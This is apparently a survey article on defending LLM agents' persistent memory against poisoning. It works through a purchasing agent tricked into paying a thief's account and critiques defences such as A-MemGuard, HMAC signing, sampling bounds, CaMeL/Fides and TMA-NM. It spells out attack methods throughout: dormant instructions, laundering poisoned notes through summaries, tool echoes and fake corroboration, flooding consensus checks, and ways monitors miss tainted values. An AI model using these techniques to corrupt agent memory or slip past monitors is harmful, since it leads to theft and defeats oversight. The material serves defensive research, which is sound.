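A-MemGuard retrieves several memories related to the user's request and has the model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, then scores each chain by how far it diverges from the others. If a chain's score exceeds a threshold, the agent ignores the memory that produced it and stores the faulty chain as a "lesson" in a separate memory. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with the stored lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one of them. The lessons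 are meant to stop a mistake from becoming a precedent for later ones.

Wei and colleagues report that their method, A-MemGuard, reduced attack success by over 97 per cent in tests with a health-record agent, and by more than 60 per cent for attacks that made the agent store its own errors. They assume that most of the memory is harmless and that the attacker can add only a small share of entries. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent forgeries, because the forgeries then become the consensus. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, propose checking the entries' metadata for such coordinated writes, since an attack whose sentences each look harmless may still arrive in an unusual batch.

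A consensus check also needs at least two records to compare, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard, had to skip the check whenever there was only one. The purchasing agent has only one record when a supplier is new, which is also when the attack is most likely to work. Agreement with past entries is evidence of truth only for facts that rarely change. If an old supplier really has changed banks, the one correct note disagrees with years of earlier notes, and a consensus check would favour the closed account.

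### The MemPoison benchmark

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a wide range of defences on the same attacks. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases, run on ten models and three kinds of memory store, and divides attacks into three levels. In direct corruption, one entry contains the whole falsehood, such as a wrong address for a company's software service. In compositional corruption, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several entries. The attacker might write in one entry that the company has two software environments, in another that the newer one is faster, and in a third that the newer one is at the attacker's address. In dormant corruption, an entry has no effect until a particular task comes up, as with an instruction to send a hidden copy of every month-end report to an outside address.

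The table gives the share of cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker intended, averaged over the models. The last column gives accuracy on the same tasks without poison.

| Defence | Direct | Compositional | Dormant | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language-model judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
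| Trust scoring, after Sunil and colleagues | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check removed about 90 per cent of direct corruption, 56 per cent of compositional corruption and 64 per cent of dormant corruption. Gao and colleagues attribute the two weaker results to a structural limitation: the check examines each entry as it is written, before the other pieces of a compositional corruption or the task that triggers a dormant one are present.

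That explanation fits compositional attacks better than dormant ones. The language-model judge removed about three quarters of dormant corruption, a slightly larger share than it removed of direct corruption. An instruction to copy reports to a stranger is suspicious when the agent stores it, even if it takes effect a month later. Compositional attacks have a different weakness, because the agent has to retrieve all the pieces together. Ranking by source reliability reduced compositional attacks to 17 per cent but barely affected the other kinds.

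The cases were also fixed in advance, so no attacker rewrote them after seeing the defence. The sleeper-memory study showed how much an attacker can gain by improving the wording. The rates in the table should therefore not be taken as limits on what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### The argument that no filter can give a guarantee

*SMSR*, a June 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Tarun Sharma, claims that filters of this kind can never give a worst-case guarantee. Its theorem covers any fixed filter that uses only an entry's content and the user's question to decide whether to admit the entry. It assumes that an attacker can always find fluent text whose vector is close to the question's.

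In the proof, the attacker writes a long passage on the topic of the expected question and adds one false claim. The search returns the passage because it is relevant. The false claim barely changes the passage's vector, so, according to the proof, the filter admits it. Since at least one hostile entry always gets through, nobody can state a useful upper limit on the attacker's success.

The theorem is false as stated, because a filter that refuses every entry is fixed, uses only content, and lets no hostile entry through. The proof also covers only filters based on similarity. It shows that a hostile passage can get past such a filter by being close to the question in topic, but a filter could use other features, for example by refusing every passage that contains an account number.

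The conclusion still follows from a simpler argument. Suppose two companies use the same filter and each have a supplier with the same name. Each company's agent receives the sentence "The supplier now uses account 222" and later gets the same question. The sentence is true at the first company, but at the second it is false and was written by a thief. A filter that depends only on the sentence and the question must make the same decision at both companies. Admitting the sentence poisons the second agent's memory, while rejecting it prevents the first agent from learning the correct account. Making the filter random does not help, because the sentence would still have the same chance of being admitted at both companies.

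This version of the argument needs no assumption about vectors. It also shows that a defence can avoid the problem by using information from outside the text, as a filter does when it looks up the account in the supplier register. A limit on how many entries an attacker can write is another kind of outside information, and the second half of SMSR depends on such a limit. The preprint therefore goes too far in concluding that a record of origin at writing is "necessary". The argument also does not show that filters are useless, because a filter without a guarantee can still stop most of the attacks it meets, as several did in MemPoison.

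### Signing entries

The first half of *SMSR* protects the database. When the server stores an entry, it also stores a code:

code = HMAC_*K*(content ‖ session ‖ time)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code from a text and a secret key *K*. The symbol ‖ joins the parts into one text. At retrieval, the server recomputes the code and discards any entry whose stored code does not match. Someone without the key can only guess the code, with a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of success per attempt.

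Sharma tested this on 15 questions about the policies of a fictional company, such as the largest expense that needs no approval. The attacker inserted false policies directly into the database, as someone might after finding a badly configured server. Without signatures, the attack succeeded in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, even when the attacker had written the entries to evade a simple content filter, but it never succeeded with signatures.

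The server signs anything stored through the normal channel, including whatever a legitimate user gets the agent to store. When the attacker was such a user, signing alone left the attack success rate at 93 to 100 per cent. Signing also fails when the agent writes the poison itself. The purchasing agent's note about the thief's account would carry a valid code, because the agent wrote it through the normal channel after reading the web page. Signing would have stopped none of the attacks by web page, document or email described so far.

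Signing does not fully protect even against an intruder in the database. HMAC uses the same key to create and check codes, so anyone who takes over the service that checks entries can also forge them. An intruder with an old backup could restore an entry the company had deleted, such as a supplier's former account number, and its code would still match. Preventing this requires a separate record of which entries are current. Changing the key regularly limits the damage from a stolen key, but in SMSR it also invalidates every older memory.

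### Sampling from the retrieved entries

The second half of *SMSR* addresses poisoned entries that have a valid signature. It describes a way to limit the chance that these entries determine the answer, even though some may be among the search results. The server retrieves *m* entries, more than the agent needs, of which *t* are poisoned. It draws *k* of the *m* entries at random, and the agent answers from those alone. The server repeats this *n* times with fresh draws and returns the majority answer.

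Let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*m*, *k*) possible draws, all equally likely, and C(*m* − *t*, *k*) of them contain no poison. The chance of a clean draw is therefore

*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

If one of 20 retrieved entries is poisoned and each draw takes five, the probability that a draw omits the poisoned entry is 11,628 / 15,504, or 0.75. Ranking first among the retrieved entries doesn't make the poisoned entry more likely to be drawn, because the draw ignores rank.

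For the worst case, suppose that every draw with poison in it produces the attacker's answer. The attacker then wins if more than half of the draws contain poison. For an odd number of draws, the probability of this is

*δ* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *p*)^*i* *p*^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

With five draws and one poisoned entry, the terms for three, four and five contaminated draws are 0.0879, 0.0146 and 0.0010. They add up to 0.1035, or 10.4 per cent. The same formula gives the other bounds below.

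| Poisoned entries among 20 | Chance of a clean draw | Bound with 5 draws | Bound with 7 draws | Entries to retrieve for a bound of at most 10% with 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 10.4% | 7.1% | 21 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 40.2% | 38.6% | 39 |
| 3 | 39.9% | 68.4% | 71.2% | 57 |

Two more draws lower the bound with one poisoned entry, barely lower it with two and raise it with three. As the number of draws grows, the share of clean draws settles near *p*, so a clean majority becomes more likely if *p* is above one half and less likely if it is below. With one poisoned entry, 65 draws would bring the bound below one in 10,000 but would take 130 model calls per question. If there were actually two poisoned entries, the same 65 draws would leave the bound at about 20 per cent.

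Retrieving more entries also lowers the bound, and retrieving about 19 for each poisoned one keeps it near 10 per cent. The preprint states that with five or more poisoned entries the bound stays near 100 per cent however many entries the server retrieves, but by its own formula the bound is 9.5 per cent when five of 95 retrieved entries are poisoned.

A bound of 10.4 per cent applies to one question. If ten questions in a row retrieve the same poisoned entry, and the server makes fresh draws each time, the chance of at least one malicious answer can be as high as

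1 − (1 − 0.1035)¹⁰ = 0.665

For the purchasing agent, that would mean a two-in-three chance of at least one wrong account number over ten invoices from the same supplier. The company would need a much lower figure if each wrong answer led directly to an irreversible payment.

### The measured rate and the cost

Sharma ran each of the 15 policy questions 30 times against a memory with enough legitimate entries to fill the pool of 20. With one poisoned entry in the pool, the attack succeeded in 8.0 per cent of the 450 trials (95 per cent confidence interval 5.8 to 10.9 per cent). Sharma calls this "safely below" the bound of 10.4 per cent, although the interval includes the bound. The success rate was also 8.0 per cent with a second Claude model. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote and signed the poison itself. The defence reduced attack success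 in this test from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent in 150 trials.

In a smaller memory of ten legitimate entries and one to three poisoned ones, attack success exceeded the bounds when the poisoned entries were paraphrases of one another. It was 43.1, 83.1 and 96.2 per cent, against bounds of 41.5, 81.2 and 94.5 per cent. Chance could explain each excess, but a flaw in the procedure would also raise attack success. The proof assumes that the attacker needs more than half of the answers, whereas the procedure sorts answers into correct, malicious and neither, and returns the most common kind. Two malicious answers out of five can therefore tie with two of another kind, and three out of seven can win against two of each of the other kinds. Refusing to answer without a true majority would restore the bound.

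A stand-in for A-MemGuard did slightly better than sampling with the larger memory, letting 3.8 per cent of attacks succeed compared with 8.0 per cent. It produced one answer with memory and one without, and used the one without when they differed. This is much simpler than the method of Wei and colleagues, and it avoids poison largely by not using memory for facts the model cannot know from training, so the comparison provides little evidence about A-MemGuard itself.

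Sampling reduced the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90 to 85 per cent. Sharma used only 80 trials for all the utility figures, so if these were split evenly between the four configurations, the loss was a single question. The trials also used the smaller memory of ten entries, where a draw of five includes any given true entry half the time. With 20 entries, it would do so only a quarter of the time. If only one entry contains the right answer, sampling is as likely to leave it out as to leave out a single poisoned entry. Accuracy could therefore fall much further for rarely recorded facts than it did in these trials.

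### What else the bound assumes

The formula needs *t*, the number of poisoned entries that reach the pool, but nobody can observe it directly. *SMSR* suggests limiting how much each user can write, rejecting near-duplicates and keeping logs. A per-user limit does little against a hostile web page that several employees' sessions may visit. The agent can also increase *t* by copying a poisoned instruction into its own later records, as agents did in *MemoryDojo*. One such copy in the pool would raise the bound from 10.4 to 40.2 per cent.

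The procedure also depends on a judge, a language model that labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. In the tests, every question came with a correct answer and an attacker's answer. The preprint does not explain how the judge would know the correct answer in real use. If the judge did know, the agent could ask it for the answer. Sharma reports that two Claude models agreed on 97.6 per cent of 84 labels, but no person checked the labels, and two models from one company can make the same errors.

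Counting identical wordings would avoid the need for a judge, but it favours the attacker. Malicious answers tend to repeat one specific claim in similar words, whereas honest answers vary, especially when the agent does not know the answer. Two matching malicious answers can then beat three differently worded honest ones. In one run of 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time when wordings were counted and 13.3 per cent when the judge labelled the same answers. A possible compromise is to have a judge decide only whether two answers mean the same thing, and to require more than half of the answers to agree. That judge would not need to know the truth, though it could still make mistakes.

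Finally, the bound protects an agent's answers but not its actions. If the purchasing agent ran its whole task in each of five draws, it might pay the invoice five times before the vote. It could instead use the draws only to look up the account number, and call the payment tool once if more than half of the answers agree. Even then, the bound would cover only the account number. The vote would not cover a poisoned note that told the agent to email the thief a copy of the invoice, unless the company also put every other tool call through the same procedure.

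## Limiting what a memory can authorise according to its origin

The sentence "The supplier now uses account 222" can be true at one company and a thief's lie at another, so a filter that reads only the sentence cannot treat both correctly. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, put a number on this limit. Suppose a system reads some text, with nothing to show who wrote which part, and decides whether the agent may pay the account given there. Then

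P(accept | genuine notice) − P(accept | forged notice) ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between genuine and forged texts. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a genuine text is in the set and the probability that a forged one is. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95 per cent of genuine notices, it must also accept at least 85 per cent of forged ones. A thief who copies the format and typical content of genuine notices can reduce the distance to zero.

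The alternative is to record where each entry came from and use that origin to limit what the entry may authorise, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether the entry is true. The purchasing agent may still read a note from an unknown website and mention it in an answer, but it cannot use the note to decide where to send money.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and uses those labels to work out the label of anything made from the data. Louck traces the idea to work by Denning and Biba in the 1970s. The purchasing agent needs only two labels, trusted and untrusted, and one rule for combining them: a result is trusted only if all its inputs are. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a finer version in which the label lists everyone who could have written the data,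 and combined data carries the combined list.

A policy then states which labels an action requires. Costa and colleagues allow a consequential action only if the tool call and all its arguments are trusted. If a company trusts its supplier register and distrusts web pages, the agent can pay an account number taken from the register but not one taken from a web page. The rule doesn't check whether the number is correct, so it also blocks payment to a genuine new account that the supplier announces on its own website.

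In an ordinary program, software can track a value from one variable to the next. A language model mixes everything in its prompt, so it is safest to assume that its output depends on the whole prompt. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the combined label of everything in the prompt. Under this rule, once the purchasing agent has read one web page, every later tool call in the session counts as untrusted, including a payment to the correct account.

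### CaMeL and Fides

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and Microsoft's Fides reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that in CaMeL, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the plan needs something from a web page, a second, quarantined model extracts it but cannot send instructions back to the first. This separation protects the sequence of steps, but a hostile page could still corrupt a value they use. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and a policy checks these tags before each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says this check can catch an altered recipient address, for example,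 and reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects fewer tasks to fail because of CaMeL as models get better at planning and writing code.

Fides lets the planning model react to tool results as they arrive. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model a question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, it gives the planner at most one bit of information from the untrusted text. The policy can also set different rules for different arguments of the same call. For a payment, it could require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted reference line.

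Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model long since surpassed. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against Fides. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security, while the hidden variables let Fides complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have stopped. On banking tasks without an attack, the checks reduced the basic planner's completion rate from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent, while Fides completed 52.5 per cent with the same checks. Many of the lost tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

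The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This isolates the policy's effect, but it leaves out the labelling mistakes a company might make when it does not know where attacks will come from.

### How stored memory loses the label

If the memory store drops the labels, the purchasing agent will retrieve its note about account 222 three weeks later as unlabelled text from its own memory. A system that treats memory as trusted will then allow the agent to take the account number from the note.

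*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a help-desk agent that reads a log entry from a phishing address. The entry states that a user named Bob is a verified administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights and records "Bob has admin" in persistent memory, which leads a later session to give his requests extra trust. Checking whether the record is true would not reveal that the agent granted these rights because of a phishing entry, since Bob does have them by then.

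Long sessions can lose the origin of text even before anything reaches a permanent store. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, in which a model summarises the conversation so far, in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software put the summary into the conversation as a user message. This matters for defences such as Progent, which derives the agent's permissions from what the user asked for. The researchers adapted Progent to derive new permissions for each request. They then tested a case in which the user stated an account, the agent read a hostile notice with a different account, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Although every component worked as intended, permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91 per cent of cases with one model writing the policy and 59 per cent with another, whereas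 permissions derived from the user's own words never did.

### How TMA-NM labels entries and raises their authority

Louck's single-author preprint from June 2026 proposes TMA-NM ("Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable"), a monitor that keeps an entry's label for as long as the entry exists. Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can give an entry more authority by transforming it, without the consent of the user or a trusted source.

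The monitor labels each entry when the agent writes it, based only on the channel the entry came through. Entries from the user or an authenticated tool may authorise actions. The agent's own notes may inform its decisions, and entries from an untrusted outside source have no authority over actions.

Anything derived from an untrusted entry is also untrusted, however harmless it looks. A summary therefore gets the label of its least trusted source. The monitor usually cannot observe what happens inside a tool, so it labels the tool's output trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every argument and memory passed to it is trusted.

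An agent can still act on an untrusted value if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it. For a bank account, these might be the supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. The user can also approve the action with a single-use token that contains the tool, the value, the amount, the time and a number that never repeats. If the account number changes between approval and payment, the action no longer matches the token and the monitor refuses it.

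Before a consequential action, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. Read the value that matters for security from the tool call, such as the account number.
2. Look for untrusted entries among the retrieved memories that led to this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. Look for an unused user approval of exactly this action. If there is one, mark it as used and allow the action.
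5. Otherwise, refuse.

In practice, when the monitor refuses an action, the user is asked to confirm it. The monitor also records each decision in a log where any later edit can be detected, but the log does not block actions.

The procedure does not fully enforce the labels. An agent's own note is supposed only to inform, but step 2 checks only for untrusted entries. If the agent swaps two digits when copying an account number from the register into a note, the note has no untrusted ancestor, so the monitor allows the payment.

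### The bank-details note with and without laundering

Suppose the register lists the supplier's account as 111, and the thief's web page gives 222. If the agent stores the page's sentence word for word as a note, the monitor labels the note untrusted. Three weeks later, the agent calls the payment tool with account 222. The monitor finds the note in step 2, no trusted source that confirms 222 in step 3, and no approval in step 4, so it refuses the payment.

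Louck describes three ways to launder such a note:

- In self-summarization, the agent rewrites the page in its own words. A defence that tries to reconstruct where the note came from may lose the connection and treat the note as the agent's own. In TMA-NM, the note inherits the page's label, so the monitor refuses the payment as before.
- In a trusted-tool echo, the agent passes the page to, say, the company's own document reader, which returns "Account: 222". The number now comes from an authenticated company tool. TMA-NM labels the output untrusted because the input was.
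- In manufactured corroboration, the thief puts account 222 on three websites and in an email. The agent then has four notes that agree, which might satisfy a consensus check. TMA-NM counts no trusted sources among them.

If the supplier really moves to account 333 and announces this by email, the monitor refuses the first payment too. An employee can phone the supplier and approve 333 for that invoice. Each later invoice needs another approval until someone updates the register. After that, the agent can take the number from the register, and step 2 no longer finds an untrusted source.

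The strict inheritance rule matters because, under a weaker one, the origin label could lose its effect as new entries are derived from old ones. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses origin as one part of a risk score. Two of its eight signals, origin and the path an entry has taken between agents, have weights of 0.24 and 0.20. Together they can add at most 0.44 to the score, and the system blocks retrieval only at 0.48, so a plainly worded entry can pass this test whatever its origin. A derived entry also inherits only part of the risk of the entry it came from. Other rules in the system may catch such an entry, and the system did well in the paper's tests, but those mostly used attackers who did not know about the guard.

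### What the model checker covered

Louck wrote the formal model in TLA+, a language for specifying systems as states and steps. The model has three memory slots and two sessions, and Louck used the TLA+ model checker to check three claims. The first is that laundering can defeat any gate that relies on content or on a reconstructed link to an entry's source. For this claim, the checker produced a short run in which the agent writes an untrusted entry, paraphrases it and acts on it. The second is that security fails in the model if the monitor does not fix an entry's origin when the entry is written. The third is that TMA-NM's rules, with a threshold of two confirming sources, hold in all 3,270 states the model can reach.

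The claim about content has the same exception as the theorem in *SMSR*, because laundering cannot defeat a gate that refuses everything. A model checker also tests only the gate rules written into the model, so it cannot by itself settle a claim about every possible gate.

To go beyond the small model, Louck used an inductive invariant, a condition that includes the security property and that no step can break. The checker started from every state that meets the condition, including states that normal operation would never reach, and confirmed that the condition still holds after any single step. Louck extended the result to any number of memory slots and sessions by hand. Writing fills only an empty slot, raising an entry's authority requires two trusted sources, and acting requires the security condition itself. Paraphrasing changes only the text and the reconstructed link, which the gate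 never reads. None of this depends on the size of the memory. The argument is convincing, but no proof checker has verified the general version.

The step for paraphrasing also shows the limit of the proof. In the proof's model, a paraphrase changes an existing entry and keeps its origin. In a running agent, a language model writes a summary as new text, based on everything in its prompt. The proof assumes that software then gives this text the right label.

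*PerMIT* was designed independently of TMA-NM. Its proofs, verified by the proof checker Lean, cover a single user and runs of any length. They are stronger than TMA-NM's in this respect, but they too assume correct labels and do not cover whether the deployed software matches the model.

### The tests on eight models

Louck tested five kinds of defence on eight models, including gpt-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all eight. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through, averaged across the three forms of laundering. All five defences allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

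| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing each entry's ancestry | 0% | 47% |
| CaMeL/Fides-style control with memory treated as clean | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

For TMA-NM, this means that no attack succeeded in 192 runs of the direct attack or in 192 runs of each form of laundering. But the figures depend less on the models than the table suggests. Each defence was a fixed rule that either stopped a form of attack completely or had no effect on it, so the language model determined only how often the agent tried to take the action. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 74 per cent of cases with self-summarization, 68 per cent with a tool echo and 61 per cent with manufactured corroboration. Ancestry tracing blocked only manufactured corroboration, so the average success rate against it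 was (74 + 68 + 0) / 3, or about 47 per cent. The zeros therefore confirm that the program applies its rule correctly when the labels are right, but they don't show how often the labels would be right in a real company.

Louck also tested whether better calibration could fix content screening. A language model scored each entry from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the system used a score threshold to decide which entries to block. The test used three models.

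| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed, of 27 | Laundered attacks that succeeded, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 23 | 15 |
| 50 | 24 | 18 |
| 75 | all 27 | 21 |
| 100 | all 27 | 45 |

No threshold stopped every attack while allowing every legitimate action. A stronger judge might do better at each threshold, but it still could not tell a forged note from an identical genuine one.

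Louck also ran an ablation, removing one mechanism at a time, with three other kinds of attack text: openly hostile, disguised, and containing fake claims of verification. Without origin labels, the attacks succeeded in 44, 28 and 22 per cent of cases, the same as with no defence. Without the route for raising an entry's authority, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell from 96 to 77 per cent. Removing the log changed neither attack success nor task completion. Louck calls inheritance the keystone of the design but never removed it on its own, and the attack texts differed in wording rather than in how they were laundered. The ablation therefore supports origin labels and confirmation but does not measure what inheritance contributes.

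A test with Mem0, the memory product that stores extracted facts, is more useful to a company wanting to build something similar. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, which could easily destroy a label kept inside the text. Louck's monitor kept the labels in its own record, outside the store, and the attack success rate fell from 50 per cent to zero in 96 episodes.

### Whether the comparison with CaMeL and Fides was fair

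The version of CaMeL and Fides in Louck's benchmark treated everything in memory as trusted. Louck says this gives the defence "its best-case assumption", but it is also why the defence did no better than an undefended agent. According to *PerMIT*, the result applies to that configuration and does not show that every use of CaMeL or Fides would fail the same way.

The formal model behind Fides supports this objection. When a tool may write to stored data, the model gives that data a label that combines the labels of the tool call, its arguments and the data the tool may have read. If this stored data includes the agent's memory, the poisoned note is still labelled untrusted when the agent retrieves it, and the policy can stop the payment. Costa and colleagues did not test this with notes from earlier sessions, so it is only a property of their model. Louck's comparison shows what happens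 when a company tracks labels during a session but leaves out the memory store, which is an easy mistake to make. It does not show that information-flow control is unsuited to memory, and TMA-NM is itself a form of information-flow control.

In Louck's main benchmark, the defence allowed an action when an entry's ancestry was unclear. A separate test with three models used a version that refused such actions. This reduced the success rate of attacks through self-summarization from 78 per cent to zero, but attacks through tool echoes still succeeded in 74 per cent of cases. The stricter version also blocked every legitimate action with unclear ancestry.

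### When a label or a trusted source is wrong

All of TMA-NM's guarantees assume that the monitor labels each entry with its true origin, which is difficult even for messages the user sends. If an employee pastes an email from the thief into the chat, a monitor that goes strictly by the channel labels the text as coming from the user. *PerMIT* labels pasted text as untrusted, while Fei and colleagues count it as the user's. A monitor that relied on a message's position in the conversation would also have labelled all 1,108 compaction summaries as user input.

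Fei and colleagues propose a gate that attaches a cryptographic code to each user message on arrival and carries the exact text through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the software that decides on permissions receives only the user's own messages. Even with valid codes, someone could replay an old instruction or leave out a later cancellation, so the gate also checks that the list of messages is complete and in order. If the check fails, the gate permits no action. An attacker can therefore block the agent but cannot widen its permissions. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker's action went through.

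This gate would help the purchasing agent only if the employee stated the account number. If the employee just writes "pay this invoice", the company still needs an authenticated source for the number, such as the register.

Trusted tools raise a similar problem. The company's email system can return a thief's message even if the system is authentic and the agent's search request is clean, so it should not be on the list of tools whose whole output the monitor trusts. Fei and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each field of a tool's output whether to trust it. The monitor might trust the sender's address supplied by a mail server, for example, but not the text of the message. If clerks update the register from suppliers' emails, a thief who deceives a clerk can get a false account into the register, and the monitor will trust that account.

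Requiring two confirming sources limits the damage an attacker can do by controlling one. In a test with three models, an attacker who controlled one source never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent sources succeeded in 67 per cent of cases. When the two sources shared the same upstream data, the attacker also succeeded in 67 per cent of cases if the monitor only counted sources, but never if it had a record of the connection. Somebody has to find and record these connections. Louck recommends at least three sources for irreversible actions such as large payments, and a specific user approval for the most serious ones. Many companies will not have three independent records of a supplier's bank account, and Louck does not establish how often even two exist.

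### Knowing which memory supplied the account number

Step 2 of Louck's procedure requires the monitor to find the memory entries that led to a value. The tool call contains the account number but doesn't show where the model got it. In Louck's largest study, which had no successful attack in 4,032 runs, the monitor traced values to memories by matching text. Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this. For example, the thief's note might say that only the last three digits of the account number have changed, to 222. The full new number would then appear nowhere in memory, and a text match could miss the note. Louck leaves a more reliable method, in which each value carries its authority with it, to future work.

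The cautious alternative is to assume that everything in the prompt influenced the value. Costa and colleagues' banking results show how much work this can block within one session, and persistent memory makes it worse. Suppose one stored note in ten is untrusted, and the agent retrieves five notes at random in each session. The chance that at least one of them is untrusted is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Under the cautious rule, everything the agent writes in those sessions is also untrusted, even if it reads nothing from outside. The share of untrusted notes keeps growing until nearly every payment needs a person's approval.

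*PerMIT* avoids much of this by giving the main model only an opaque reference in place of untrusted memories. A separate reader with no tools searches the untrusted text. If the reference ends up in a tool call, the system shows the actual value to the user or to a checking model for approval. The main model therefore cannot adapt its plan to a note's content until the user or the checking model has approved it.

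The protection also depends on which values the monitor checks. If it checks only who receives the money, a poisoned note reading "This supplier requires every invoice to be paid twice" can cause a duplicate payment that passes, since the account number is correct and comes from the register. The company would have to make the monitor also check the amount, the invoice number and anything else that could cause a loss.

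### Approvals and biased answers

TMA-NM and *PerMIT* differ in how much one approval allows. In TMA-NM, an approval covers one action with one value and one amount. In *PerMIT*, it covers an exact value for a particular tool and stays valid. If an employee approves account 333 for the payment tool, the agent may later send any approved amount there, or any amount the user has typed, even for another supplier's invoice. The broader approval reduces interruptions, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue. For irreversible payments, however, a company has good reason to prefer the narrower approval.

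Neither kind of approval helps if the employee relies on the poisoned agent for information. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence in the study. If an employee reads "222" in an answer and types "Pay the invoice to account 222", the false number arrives through the user's own channel with full authority. The approval screen should therefore show the account from the register next to the proposed one, and the monitor should fetch the registered account without going through the agent.

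### Work since June 2026

No one seems to have independently replicated Louck's tests or published an attack on TMA-NM so far. Other researchers have mainly discussed its assumptions. Karunanidhi, whose own defence assumes that attackers cannot raise the trust level of what they write, cites Louck's work as an argument that this assumption is "not free". Ding and colleagues note that binding authority to origin only works if the record of origin is trustworthy.

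*Ground Truth First* (2026), a study of memory systems over long periods of use, offers some independent evidence that laundering is a real problem, because one of Louck's channels caused a leak in the system it tested. That system stores third-party statements as claims, not as facts. It asserted none of 14 planted falsehoods in 42 trials, although it had no mechanism for limiting authority. The falsehoods were fixed in advance, so the result does not show how the system would perform against an attacker who adapts.

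## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone, and delaying those that cannot

Origin labels make it less likely that a false account number reaches the payment tool, but a wrong label or a deceived clerk can still let one through. A company therefore also has to consider how much harm each action would do if it were wrong. An agent can edit drafts freely if anyone can restore the old version, but a payment that nobody can recover should get a stricter check, a delay or both.

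### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by their effect on the outside world. With one change of name, their classes are:

- *Read-only*: the action changes nothing, as when the agent queries a database.
- *Exactly reversible*: another action restores the earlier state, as when the agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- *Compensable*: no action restores the earlier state, but a later one leaves an acceptable result. The agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, or cancel a booking for a fee.
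- *Irreversible*: no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. That definition is too broad, because it includes actions that change the register, such as setting a supplier's account number to 222.

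The paper's main result follows almost directly from the definitions. If an agent takes a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, someone has to spend money or effort compensating for it. If the action is irreversible, the user cannot fully get what they want. A better model might avoid the mistake, but it cannot make the mistake easier to correct afterwards. The company can do that only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving the payment to the end.

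Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are read-only or exactly reversible. It is a poor measure of danger. If four of the purchasing agent's eight tools belong to these two classes, the ratio is 0.5. Adding four search tools raises it to 0.67 but makes a payment to a thief no easier to recover.

### How circumstances change the class

The class belongs to an action at a particular moment, so a fixed label on each tool can be wrong. For the purchasing agent, a first classification might look like this:

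| Tool | Usual class | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Open a web page | Read-only | The web address can carry company data to an outside server |
| Save a note | Exactly reversible | The agent may act on the note or copy it before anyone deletes it |
| Reserve money in the budget | Exactly reversible | Someone else may edit the same record afterwards |
| Place an order | Compensable | The supplier may ship the goods, or its cancellation period may end |
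| Send an email | Compensable | Until the message leaves the queue, deleting it reverses the action exactly |
| Delete a supplier's file | Irreversible | An independent backup makes it reversible |
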